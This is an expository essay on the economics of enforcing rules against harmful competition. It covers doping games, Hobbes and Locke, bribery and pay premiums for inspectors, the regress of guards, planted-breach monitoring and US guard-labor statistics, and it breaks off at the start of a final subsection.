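# The cost of enforcing limits on competition, and what happens to the enforcers

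## Why limits on competition need enforcers, and why enforcers are a problem

A limit on competition is a rule against a practice that would give any one rival an edge but leaves all or most of them worse off when everyone uses it. Examples include anti-doping rules, safety certificates for airliners and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Each rival has a reason to want the rule and a reason to break it, so most limits depend on an enforcer, meaning any person, agency, state or machine that detects and punishes breaches. Enforcers cost money, and most have interests of their own. The people who rely on an enforcer cannot assume that it will still be doing its job in twenty years, or even still exist.

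Ice hockey is a mild example. Players who were free to choose skated without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring everyone to wear one (Taipei Times, 2005, retelling the work of the economist Thomas Schelling). Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with a 1969 magazine comment that players went without helmets partly out of vanity, but also because many believed a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. A rule for everyone removes the disadvantage of being the only player in a helmet and keeps the protection.

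### Two runners and a drug

Suppose that two equally good runners compete for a prize which each values at 100. A drug costs whoever takes it 20, in money and in damage to health. A runner on the drug always beats a clean one, and if both take it the odds are even again. One runner's average payoff then depends on both choices:

| | Rival stays clean | Rival takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Runner stays clean | 50 | 0 |
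| Runner takes the drug | 80 | 30 |

The drug adds 30 to a runner's payoff whatever the rival does. Both runners therefore take it and end up with 30 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had stayed clean. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to stay clean does not help, because it does not change the payoffs. Chwang (2011) observes that an athlete in this position is willing to give up the option of doping so long as everyone else gives it up too.

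Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, analysed the general case and found that only rivals with equal prospects face a pure prisoner's dilemma. When one is better than the other, each may dope some of the time, and the favourite may dope more often than the underdog yet win less often than in a clean race. Neither athlete does better on average, in any of the outcomes, than in a contest without drugs.

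But the pattern of payoffs does not determine what a rule should forbid. Before anyone asks how to enforce a limit, somebody has to decide whose losses count. Haugen (2023), in *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport*, argues that ordinary training has the same structure, because each athlete trains harder to get ahead and the efforts largely offset each other. Hardly anyone wants to ban training, presumably because it harms people less than drugs do and gives spectators a better race. Two shops that agree not to undercut each other also resemble athletes who agree not to dope, but the shops' customers pay higher prices as a result.

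If a third party tests the runners and fines the ones it catches, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the extra 30 that the drug is worth. A tester that catches one doper in two needs a fine just above 60, while one that catches one in ten needs a fine above 300, three times the value of the prize. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), likewise defines successful enforcement as making illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. Scientific American's *The Doping Game* works through such a change for professional cycling. Before the reform, a cheat runs a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, and doping against an honest rival is worth $8.9 million to him, compared with $1 million for riding clean. The reform raises the penalty to $5 million and the chance of detection to 90 percent, which takes the expected penalty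 from $0.1 million to $4.5 million. It also makes honesty pay better by lowering the risk that a clean rider loses his place in the team.

Partial enforcement may have no effect. *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) extends the two-player model to any number of equally good athletes. If prizes fall by equal steps from rank to rank and everyone faces the same expected penalty, all the athletes dope when that penalty is below a single threshold, and none do when it is above. An agency whose budget leaves the penalty just below the threshold therefore pays for tests that change no one's conduct. If the steps are unequal, some athletes may dope while others stay clean, and the range of penalties that produces this mix widens as the number of athletes grows.

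Both calculations assume that tests never flag a clean runner. Suppose instead that the test catches half of all dopers and wrongly flags one clean runner in twenty. Deterrence now depends on the difference between the two rates, so the fine must exceed about 67. A clean runner then loses a little over 3 on average to mistaken fines, which is tolerable. But if the test catches only one doper in ten, with the same false-positive rate, the fine must exceed 600 and a clean runner can expect to lose more than 30. That is more than the 20 he would have lost to the drug, so both runners would be better off with no ban.

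Berentsen pointed out in 2002 that tests had trouble telling some drugs, such as the blood-boosting hormone EPO, from what the body makes naturally. He also noted that a tester who lowers the threshold to catch more dopers accuses more innocent athletes. By his analysis, the Olympic rules of the time could not always both deter doping and leave athletes willing to take part.

### Hobbes's sovereign and Locke's lion

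In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes arrived at the runners' predicament without using numbers. He starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Equals who want the same thing have equal hopes of getting it, so they become enemies. Each has to fear attack, and the safest course is to strike first and master as many others as he can. Hobbes grants that some people would gladly stay within modest bounds, but they cannot last long on defence alone while others go on conquering, so they have to expand too.

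Agreements alone do not protect them, because whoever performs his side first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so, in Hobbes's words, "does but betray himself to his enemy". Some power must be able to punish a breach, and the punishment must outweigh the benefit people expect from it, as the runners' fine had to. In Part II of the book, on the commonwealth, Hobbes rejects less demanding arrangements. A few extra men on the other side can defeat a small alliance, and the members of a league formed for a single war fall out after the victory. He thinks bees and ants can live together without a coercive power because their private good is the same as their common good. Human beings, he argues, must each covenant with every other to hand all their strength to one man or one assembly.

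The sovereign is not a party to that covenant, so Hobbes concludes in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, that the sovereign cannot break it. He adds the practical argument that if a subject accused the ruler of breaking the terms and the ruler denied it, no judge could decide between them, and they would be back to settling the dispute by force. Hobbes expects the objection that this leaves subjects at the mercy of the ruler's lusts and passions. He answers that the worst a government does to its people in general is barely noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war, and that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because their own strength depends on their subjects' vigour.

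John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) treats the same lack of a judge as the decisive argument against absolute rule. Locke argues that people leave the state of nature because everyone there is judge in his own case. An absolute monarch is still judge in his own case, so he and his subjects remain in the state of nature. The subjects are worse off than before, because they have given up the right to defend themselves and the monarch commands an army. Locke writes in section 93 that people who accept this arrangement guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He admits that such a monarch keeps courts and settles disputes among his subjects, but compares him to an owner who stops his working animals from hurting one another because he profits from them.

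Hobbes and Locke think the ruler has much the same motive, an owner's interest in having productive subjects. Hobbes finds this reassuring, but Locke thinks it protects people only as far as they are useful, and wants laws that bind the lawmakers too. Their disagreement depends on two factual questions, how much damage unchecked enforcers do and whether a checked enforcer can still keep the peace. Hobbes was sure that it could not, and blamed the English civil war on the opinion that king, lords and commons shared the sovereign power. The later history of constitutional government is strong evidence against him on the second question, but little evidence of how bad an enforcer has to be before people would do better without one.

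Others doubt that the enforcer must stand outside the group. Hurwicz notes that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner stress enforcement as Hobbes does, but leave it to the group's members, who punish one another. Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, adds a norm of fair play to the athletes' payoffs and finds that the game can then have two stable outcomes. Either everyone stays clean, which is better for all, or everyone dopes. The athletes' main difficulty is then trusting each other to stay clean, which may require much less than a sovereign. But doping is still the less risky choice in this game for an athlete who is unsure what the others will do.

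### How enforcers fail

Locke's complaint about monarchs is an extreme case of what economists call the principal-agent problem. It is hard to get someone to act for you when their interests differ from yours and you cannot fully see what they do. The runners are the principals and the tester is their agent. If they pay him a flat wage, he may skip the tests and report that all is well, but if they pay him for each doper he catches, he has a reason to accuse clean runners. Bribery makes the problem worse, because a runner who faces a fine of 300 would pay up to 300 for the tester's silence. The cheap policy of rare tests and huge fines therefore also raises the bribe a tester can demand. The runners can hire a second official to watch the first, but then somebody has to watch the second, a difficulty known as the regress of guards.

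An enforcer can fail in four ways, which call for different remedies. Drift means that the enforcer gradually departs from its task, though no one has corrupted or replaced it, as when a testing agency comes to care mostly about the number of samples it processes. Capture means that those whom the enforcer polices steer it towards their own interests and away from the public's. They may do this through bribes, the prospect of later jobs, or simply being the only people who understand the equipment. Displacement means that a rival enforcer, who may be better or worse at the work, takes over the role. Evasion means that the policed spend money and effort on avoiding detection or punishment instead of complying. The enforcer stays in place and honest, but in time the rule may bind only those who would have kept it anyway. Several of these failures can happen together; for example, an agency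 that evasion has made useless is easy to displace.

### Selection among enforcers

Enforcers and ways of enforcing are subject to selection, which doesn't require genes: some survive and spread while others shrink or disappear. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a similar process among whole societies. Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory, and foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease, so most people would probably not have chosen farming, but it spread because it helped groups hold land.

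Enforcers vary in how strict they are, whom they hire, how they pay their staff, how much they take in bribes and which breaches they pursue first. Statutes, training, promotion habits and imitation by other agencies preserve these traits after the people who introduced them have left. Whoever can sustain or remove an enforcer does the selecting. Voters dismiss officials, clients who can choose their inspector switch to another, and legislatures cut or raise budgets. War removes states that cannot defend themselves. Hobbes saw kings as standing towards each other "in the state and posture of gladiators", because no power above them suppresses their rivalry the way they suppress rivalry among their subjects.

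How well enforcers do their job then depends on what the selector rewards. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended the arrangement with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Ambition had the same effect there as honesty would have had. But in an agency where supervisors live off their share of the bribes, ambitious members would rise by collecting the most. The other selectors don't necessarily reward good enforcement either. A client may prefer the inspector who finds nothing, and a state may win its wars while it treats its own people badly.

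Locke has a version of this argument too. He supposes that early rulers generally used their power for the public good, since young societies would not have survived otherwise. Later, through ambition and luxury, princes came to have interests separate from their people's. On this reading, outside pressure had kept rulers serving the public, and they stopped doing so as it eased. Locke offers this as conjecture about a past without records, but it suggests why an enforcer's early good conduct is weak evidence about its later conduct. Assadi adds that when technology changes quickly, conditions shift before the institutions that suit them have had time to spread, so selection may not have weeded out the bad designs.

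### What enforcement costs

The enforcer's budget is the cost people quote most often, because it is published. Without enough of it, Hurwicz says, "even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia". The second cost is compliance, which falls on honest competitors. A clean runner gives samples, keeps records and avoids an ordinary cold remedy that might trigger the test. The third is what evaders spend to avoid being caught. Haugen and colleagues note that athletes who mask their doping take more drugs than they otherwise would, with more side effects, so a ban that fails can do more harm to health than no ban. The fourth is wrongful punishment, which the runners' example showed can outweigh everything the rule was meant to save. The fifth is the damage a bad enforcer does with powers granted for a good purpose, which ranges from petty extortion to the absolute rule Locke warned about.

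A fine doesn't belong in the total cost of enforcement, because it only moves money from the runner to the treasury. A suspension does, because the runner loses a season that nobody else gains. A bribe is also a transfer, and its harm lies mainly in the breach it hides. Mutual doping lowers the two runners' combined welfare by 40, so if only their welfare counts, a ban that works perfectly is worth at most 40, and the five costs together must be less than that for the ban to be worthwhile.

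## How much inspection a rule needs, and who inspects the inspectors

An enforcer seldom has to check everybody. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, worked out how much checking is enough. His essay, first published in 1968, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice that people make when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

Let g be what a firm gains from a breach, p the chance that it has to pay for it, and f the fine. As with the two runners, the threat of a fine deters a firm that cares only about its average payoff when

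p × f ≥ g.

Suppose each of the 1,000 firms in an industry can gain 100 from a breach, such as skipping a safety test, and courts can collect at most 500 from any firm. An inspection costs 5 and always uncovers a breach. The chance of inspection must then be at least 100/500, or one in five, because every firm gains by cheating if the chance is even slightly lower. The regulator therefore needs 200 inspections a year, which cost 1,000 in total.

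Real firms differ, and the last few breaches cost the most to prevent. If 100 of these firms stood to gain 200 instead of 100, deterring them as well would take another 200 inspections, at a cost of 1,000. That is 10 for each extra breach prevented, compared with little more than 1 for each of the other 900. Becker therefore asked how many offences a society should permit, and answered that it should spend more on enforcement only while the extra spending prevents more harm than it costs. He subtracted the offender's gain from the harm. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, accepted most of this reasoning but saw no evidence that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gains from his crime. Their disagreement matters for limits on competition, because much of a cheat's gain comes from his rivals. Counting his gain cancels their loss and leaves only the waste and the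 harm to outsiders, so it justifies less inspection than counting their losses in full.

Stigler complained that agencies had no measure of the right amount of enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices American trade practices, reported that in fiscal 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants for the labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases. Those figures don't show whether it inspected far too much or far too little. The Secret Service put the public's losses from counterfeit money in fiscal 1967 at about $1.66 million, and Stigler guessed that the service spent half of its $17 million budget on preventing such losses. That is about five times the loss, but the loss may be small because of the spending. Stigler wanted the service to ask whether spending one more dollar on enforcement would prevent a dollar of counterfeit money from being passed.

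### Rare inspections and ruinous fines

Only the product of p and f matters in Becker's condition, so a regulator can replace inspections with larger fines. For the 1,000 firms the exchange looks like this:

| Fine | Inspections needed | Cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 10 |

Becker accepted that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost none of them and punish the few who are caught extremely harshly. He thought the saving on police and judges might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught so few criminals but punished those they convicted so severely.

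The most obvious obstacle is that a firm with 500 cannot pay a fine of 5,000. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) includes this limit in its model and finds that the best fine takes everything the offender owns, after which only more inspection can add deterrence. Prison can punish people who have no money, but it is much more expensive than a fine, because the prisoner loses his liberty and earnings and everyone else pays for the guards and buildings.

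Another obstacle Becker mentions is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high, in which case raising the penalty lowers the chance of conviction. He also shows that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equally large increase in the punishment. He took studies of seven major American felonies as evidence that most offenders like risk. Company managers may not, and a cautious manager would fear a rare, ruinous fine more than the formula implies.

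Mistaken fines weaken deterrence here as they did for the runners, as Stigler also argues. Suppose one in twenty inspections of honest firms ends in a mistaken fine. The regulator must now make 211 inspections a year instead of 200, and it wrongly fines ten or eleven honest firms 500 each. With a fine of 50,000, it would inspect about two firms a year and wrongly fine one roughly every ten years. The average annual sum of wrongful fines is the same under both policies, but the larger fine falls entirely on one firm and destroys it.

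Stigler objects to uniformly heavy penalties mainly because they remove what he calls marginal deterrence, the extra punishment for a worse offence. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take 5,000. Suppose the firms can also commit a graver breach, worth 150 to each of them, and the regulator fines every breach 500 and inspects one firm in five. The minor breach now yields nothing on average and the grave one yields 50, so every firm commits the grave one. If the regulator cut the fine for the minor breach to 200, that breach would yield 60 and the firms would return to it. To deter both breaches with fines of 500, the regulator would have to make 300 inspections at a cost of 1,500. Heavy fines for small breaches are therefore safe only when the regulator inspects often enough to deter the large ones.

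The example also leaves out what firms spend on hiding a breach, which is a large part of the cost of anti-doping.

### Bribes, extortion and bounties

The 200 inspections deter nobody unless the inspectors report what they find. A firm caught cheating owes 500, but the inspector can take a bribe not to report it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the firm and the inspector always agree on a bribe, and its size depends on their bargaining power. In their numerical example, it is 70 percent of the fine. A guilty firm in our industry would then pay 350, a breach would cost 70 on average instead of 100, and all 1,000 firms would cheat. The regulator would need 286 inspections to restore deterrence. An inspector who could extract the full 500 would deter firms as much as the fine does, but the treasury would get none of the money.

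Inspectors can also demand money from honest firms by threatening to frame them. In their example, Polinsky and Shavell assume that an honest person is three-tenths as likely to face such a threat as a guilty person is to be detected. With the same ratio, our regulator would need to increase its inspections to 409, at a cost of 2,045, more than twice the original budget.

Polinsky and Shavell recommend the heaviest possible fines for bribery and framing, but none for extortion. They argue that if the state punishes extortion, some inspectors will continue anyway, and their victims will risk a fine for paying as well as losing the money. Other inspectors will stop extorting and frame people instead, which is worse. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a penalty for extortion may be worthwhile if their model's assumptions are changed.

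The regulator could outbid the firms by paying an inspector 500 for each breach he proves, since no firm would then offer him enough to keep quiet. But the same 500 rewards him for inventing breaches, so Polinsky and Shavell settle on a reward that balances the drop in bribery against the rise in framing. Enforcers paid for detections also expect strong deterrence to cut their income. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on paying enforcers by results, takes up this problem from earlier work by Polinsky. In our industry, a bounty hunter who pays 5 for each inspection breaks even only if one firm in a hundred is cheating, so about ten of the 1,000 firms must go on breaking the rule to keep him in business.

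Penalties for corrupt inspectors can also backfire. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution from the factory an inspector monitors, probably because inspectors who hope for bribes look harder for breaches, and lose that motive when bribes become too risky. They still conclude that society should eliminate bribery, because it is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors.

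### The price of an honest inspector

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed to make the job itself too valuable to risk. Call R the amount by which the job is worth more to the inspector than the best alternative he could find, counting future pay and pension. A firm offers him a bribe b, and the chance that somebody catches him taking it is q. If he refuses, he keeps R. If he accepts, then with probability 1 − q he has both b and R, and with probability q he loses both. He refuses when

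R ≥ (1 − q)(b + R), which rearranges to R ≥ b(1 − q)/q.

The firms in our example would pay bribes of up to 500, so a regulator that wants its inspectors to refuse every offer must plan for b = 500. If it catches one bribe-taker in ten, and those caught lose the bribe, the job must be worth 4,500 more than the alternative. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, derives a premium of the same form under the same assumption. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, gives the premium as b/q, or 5,000 here, which is correct if an official who is caught keeps the bribe.

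The premium falls quickly as detection improves, to 500 if the regulator catches half of all bribe-takers and to about 56 if it catches nine in ten. Higher fines save money on inspections but do not reduce the total premium needed to keep inspectors honest. If one inspector can make 100 inspections a year, the regulator employs two, and their premiums must total 9,000. If the regulator could collect a fine of 5,000, it would need only a tenth as much inspecting, but each firm would offer ten times the bribe and each job would need ten times the premium.

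A job that pays so far above the market attracts a crowd of applicants, and the premium deters misconduct less as retirement approaches, because the inspector has less future pay to lose. Becker and Stigler propose an entry bond to solve both problems. A new inspector pays in 4,500, receives the interest while he works, and gets the bond back when he retires if no evidence of misconduct has been found. He earns no more over his career than he would elsewhere, but he always has 4,500 to lose.

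Olken points out that the bond seems to let the state audit its officials as rarely as it likes, if the bond is large enough. This is Becker's argument for rare inspections, and it has the same limit, since few applicants have the money. Another problem, which Myerson raises, is that whoever controls the appointments gains by convicting an honest official and selling his post again. In our example, each false conviction would bring the regulator 4,500, more than it spends on inspections in four years.

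Field evidence supports parts of this theory. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken had the government tell randomly chosen villages that they would certainly be audited, when the usual chance was 4 percent. His team then took core samples of the roads and surveyed prices and wages to estimate how much of the reported spending was missing. It was about 28 percent in villages without the extra audits and 19 percent in villages with them, though the estimated effect on the roads ranged from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical controls. Auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most were poor paperwork, which could not support a prosecution. Inspection was therefore certain, but the chance of punishment, which p and q stand for, remained low. The audits also shifted some of the corruption into a form the auditors did not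 check, as officials' relatives became more likely to get paid work on the roads.

Olken cites a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky on the effect of pay in Buenos Aires hospitals. After the city began cracking down on corruption in 1996, the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15 percent, and they were still about 10 percent below the old level after monitoring eased. Better-paid purchasing officers got lower prices only in this later phase. That is roughly what the formula predicts, since a wage premium adds little when detection is nearly certain, and no affordable premium is large enough when detection is nearly impossible. However, the study covers one episode in one city, and the officers' wages did not change during it.

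Olken also describes research by Niehaus and Sukhtankar on a public employment scheme in India, where officials stole less from one kind of project when they could steal more from another. They became more careful because they had more to lose. R can therefore include future bribes as well as honest pay, so an official's caution doesn't prove that he is honest.

### Counting the guards

Each of these schemes needs somebody to watch the inspectors and produce the q, which brings back the problem that every guard needs another guard. Hurwicz takes the problem from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. Hurwicz remarks that nobody has an infinite supply of guards.

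Supervising inspectors takes relatively few extra people, so their number is not the real problem. If each watcher can supervise ten people, a service of 1,000 inspectors needs 100 watchers, 10 chiefs to watch them, and one head. The layers above the inspectors add a tenth of the number of inspectors, plus a hundredth, plus a thousandth, and so on, which never totals more than one ninth of that number.

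The premiums, by contrast, grow at each level of inspection. An inspector caught with a bribe of 500 stands to lose the bribe and a job premium of 4,500, so he would pay his watcher up to 5,000 for silence. If the chiefs catch one corrupt watcher in ten, each watcher's job must carry a premium of 45,000, and the sums grow tenfold again at the next level.

| Layer | People | Largest bribe each might be offered | Premium each needs | Premium for the layer |
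|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 1,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 4,500,000 |
| Watchers | 100 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Chiefs | 10 | 50,000 | 450,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Head | 1 | 500,000 | no sum is enough | – |

Each new layer has a tenth as many people as the one below it and costs the same in premiums. If watchers caught half of all bribe-takers, the premium per head would only double at each step, so each layer would cost less than the one below. But watchers who must catch more can probably supervise fewer people, which would add layers. The formula fails at the top because nobody watches the head, so q is zero and no premium can make a bribe unattractive. By this arithmetic, a hierarchy of guards can be affordable, but the formula doesn't explain why its head would be honest.

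*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, studied a milder failing, supervisors who are lazy rather than corrupt. Economists had argued that an order loses some of its force at every level it passes through. If each level carries out nine-tenths of what the level above intends, four levels carry out about two-thirds. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, the loss depends on how supervision works. If people cannot tell whether anyone is watching, pay and occasional checks can keep every level working, and loss of control need not limit the organisation's size. If they can tell, they work only while someone watches, and the losses do limit its size. In a 1979 paper, Calvo and Wellisz argued that organisations pay supervisors more than equally able subordinates because a supervisor who slackens lets everyone beneath him slacken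 too.

Unannounced checks do not help if the supervisor sides with the people he supervises. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the worker wants to hide from the owner, and the worker will pay him to suppress it. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for unwelcome evidence as the worker would pay him to hide it. The owner can also reduce how much the worker gains from hiding the evidence. Both remedies reduce the owner's profit, so a supervisor who can collude is worth less to him than one who cannot. Tirole assumes that the supervisor cannot forge evidence. If he could, the reward would encourage him to frame the worker. The model also does not cover inspectors who come to see things as the firms do without being paid, which is part of the theory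 of capture.

### Conviction, circles and planted breaches

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz takes a moderate version of this view. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out taking bribes, and some of them have enough power, money or respect to keep others honest. One such person at the head of the service could end the regress. Hurwicz thinks that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among these people, who are "rare, but not non-existent". This assumes that whoever makes the appointment can recognise such people and wants to choose them. Neither is certain, since a corrupt candidate has reason to imitate an honest one, and a post with low pay and weak supervision is worth most to someone who means to take bribes. Enforcement also requires enough people with such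 standards, and Hurwicz gives the American prohibition of alcohol as a rule that nobody ever enforced effectively.

Voters can oversee enforcers without being unusually virtuous. If elected officials supervise a corrupt agency, citizens can vote them out, which gives the next officials a selfish reason to behave better. The agency in turn enforces rules on those citizens, so the chain of oversight forms a loop. This requires free elections and voters who notice the corruption and object to it. But many of the people who benefit from an aviation rule or a drug test would never learn that an inspector had taken money.

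Hurwicz also describes a circle of guards that involves no voters. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He says the circle succeeds if being watched makes each guard behave truthfully. That condition assumes most of what needs explaining, because the three could divide the treasure between them. Myerson adds that guard 3 must know a good deal about guard 1 to judge whether guard 2 is watching properly. In a larger circle everyone would have to know about everyone else, so Myerson replaces the chain of separate watchers with a small group who hear the evidence together.

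Myerson's example is a ruler and his high officials. The ruler has a reason to dismiss officials on false charges, because he saves money and may resell the office, so he must try them in front of their colleagues. If they see him cheat one of them, they stop trusting his promises and begin to abuse their own powers or rebel, and he loses the support that keeps him in office. Members of the group don't have to be honest by nature, but each must value the shared privileges more than what he could steal alone. Myerson also assumes that rival factions would soon replace a group whose members fell out. But the officials are protecting their own treatment, and a criminal gang could meet the same conditions. This arrangement can explain why officials keep their promises to each other, but not why they would enforce a safety rule on 1,000 firms.

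A circle of officials who inspect one another can also settle into corruption. In a simple model that Olken presents, the chance of catching a corrupt official falls as more of his colleagues become corrupt. If that chance equals the share who are still honest, and the job premium and the bribe are both 500, an official does better by taking bribes only if more than half of his colleagues take them. Of two agencies with the same rules and pay, one can therefore end up entirely honest and the other entirely corrupt. A short crackdown that brings the corrupt share below half may have a permanent effect.

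David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) addresses a problem that arises when enforcement succeeds. If the threat of inspection deters all 1,000 firms, an inspector who stays at home and reports 200 clean firms will be right every time, and his employer cannot tell him from one who did the work. Rahman proposes that the employer secretly ask some of the people under inspection to break the rule, then pay the inspector for finding those breaches. Airport security services similarly send testers through checkpoints with dummy weapons. The sting that ended the bribery ring in Hurwicz's lecture was a related device, though it targeted corruption rather than idleness.

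In our industry, the regulator might plant ten breaches among the 200 inspections by asking firms to cheat, and pay the inspector 100 for each one he finds. Each inspection would then earn him 5 on average, which covers its cost, while staying at home would earn him nothing. The regulator still spends 1,000 a year, but now pays for results. If accusations need no proof, the inspector could accuse every firm without inspecting any, so the regulator must also deduct a little over 5 for each accusation against a firm it had not asked to cheat. Planting fewer breaches would mean less deliberate cheating but would require larger rewards. With only one planted breach, the reward would have to be 1,000, and an inspector who dislikes risk might not want the job.

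Planted firms would also make it risky for inspectors to take bribes. Suppose that two of the 200 inspected firms are really cheating and ten are planted. The planted firms all offer bribes, just as real cheats would, and report any inspector who accepts. Ten of every twelve offers are then traps, so q is five in six, and the premium needed to keep an inspector honest falls from 4,500 to 100.

These gains depend on secrecy. A planted firm could tell the inspector about the test and share the prize with him, and inspectors who share their experiences may learn to recognise a test. Somebody must also keep the list of planted breaches and pay out honestly. In Rahman's model the employer does this, because he wants the work done and can commit to the contract. The head of a public agency may have no such stake in the rule, and could warn a favoured inspector or deny that a breach was planted.

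## Guard labor in the United States

The inspectors and watchers in the last section belong to a much larger class of people whose work is to hold others to rules. *Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) estimates that this class made up 26.1 percent of the United States labor force in 2002, more than four times its share in 1890. Most of these people are supervisors in ordinary workplaces, and economists disagree about whether to count them.

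### Who counts as a guard

The count starts from a model of an employer who cannot fully see how hard people work. The employer sets the wage and the amount of supervision, and the worker then decides how much effort to make. More effort lowers his chance of dismissal. He works harder until the discomfort of a little more effort equals

(the resulting fall in his chance of dismissal) × (v − z),

where v is the value to him of keeping the job and z is what he can expect if he loses it. The gap v − z is the same job premium that Becker and Stigler wanted to give inspectors. Suppose extra effort lowers the chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points and the job is worth 50,000 more than losing it. The effort is then worth 1,000 to the worker. More supervisors could raise that to 1,500 by making the same effort count for 3 points. Higher unemployment could do it too, by making dismissal so unpleasant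 that the gap widens to 75,000.

For this reason Bowles and Jayadev include the unemployed, who guard nobody but make the threat of dismissal effective. They also include prisoners, as the counterpart of the state's system of punishment. The other categories fit the name "guard labor" more closely: supervisors, police, private guards, court and prison employees, soldiers, civilian employees of the defense department and the makers of military equipment. Bowles and Jayadev leave out people who make locks, alarms and guns for private use because they lacked the data.

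Supervisors were the hardest group to identify. Bowles and Jayadev used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which describes more than a thousand jobs, and picked those that deal mainly with people rather than with things or data and whose relation to those people is supervisory. For 2002 and the years before the Second World War they used the census category of managers and administrators instead. They took their readings at peaks of the business cycle, so that recessions would not swell the number of unemployed, and added an estimate of the people who had given up looking for work. The series, in percent of the labor force, runs as follows:

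| Year | Supervisors | Unemployed | Police, guards, prison staff, military and prisoners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1929 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 1948 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 18.9 |
| 1966 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 20.9 |
| 1979 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 23.4 |
| 1989 | 13.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 24.9 |
| 2002 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 26.1 |

More than half of the rise since 1890 occurred between 1929 and 1948, when the share of supervisors jumped from 1.4 to 9.8 percent. The source for the supervisor figures also changes between those years. Bowles and Jayadev report that the two sources agree closely in the years they could compare, so the change may not explain much of the jump, but a sevenfold increase in nineteen years is still suspicious. From 1948 onwards the total grew by a little over a third, much less than the fourfold rise since 1890.

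### The count without supervisors

Supervisors account for 5.9 of the 7.2 percentage points that the total gained between 1948 and 2002, but their number depends heavily on how they are defined. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright had asked large samples of workers about their authority over others, and Bowles and Jayadev used his data for 1980 to check their figure of 11.7 percent for 1979. In Wright's data, 19.7 percent of the labor force directed the tasks of more than one subordinate, 15.4 percent could affect subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal, and 10.6 percent did both. Replacing the 11.7 percent with the lowest and highest of these figures gives a 1979 total of 22.3 or 31.4 percent, a difference of 9.1 points, which is larger than the total's entire increase between 1948 and 2002.

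Excluding supervisors and the unemployed, guard labor made up 5.6 percent of the labor force in 2002, including prisoners. Bowles and Jayadev note that about one in five employees does guard labor if prisoners and the unemployed are excluded. Subtracting supervisors from that fifth leaves roughly 4 percent for police, guards, soldiers, and prison and court staff. The military share of the labor force fell from 5.4 percent in 1966 to 1.5 percent in 2002, while the share of guards and prisoners combined rose from about 1 percent to about 4.

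A later count is similar. The news site Quartz cites a figure from Bowles and Jayadev of 5.2 million Americans working in 2011 as guards, in the armed forces or in arms production, about 3.4 percent of a labor force of a little over 150 million. The official category behind the figure, "protective service occupations", also includes firefighters and animal-control officers, and private security guards make up only about a third of the category. Employment in the category grew by 9.2 percent, or 274,000 jobs, between 2003 and 2013, and the number of police officers grew faster than the number of private guards.

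### A second measure, place by place

Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, define guard labor as the occupations devoted to "labor extraction", which means getting work out of the hours an employer has paid for. By their measure, the share of the labor force in these jobs rose from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017.

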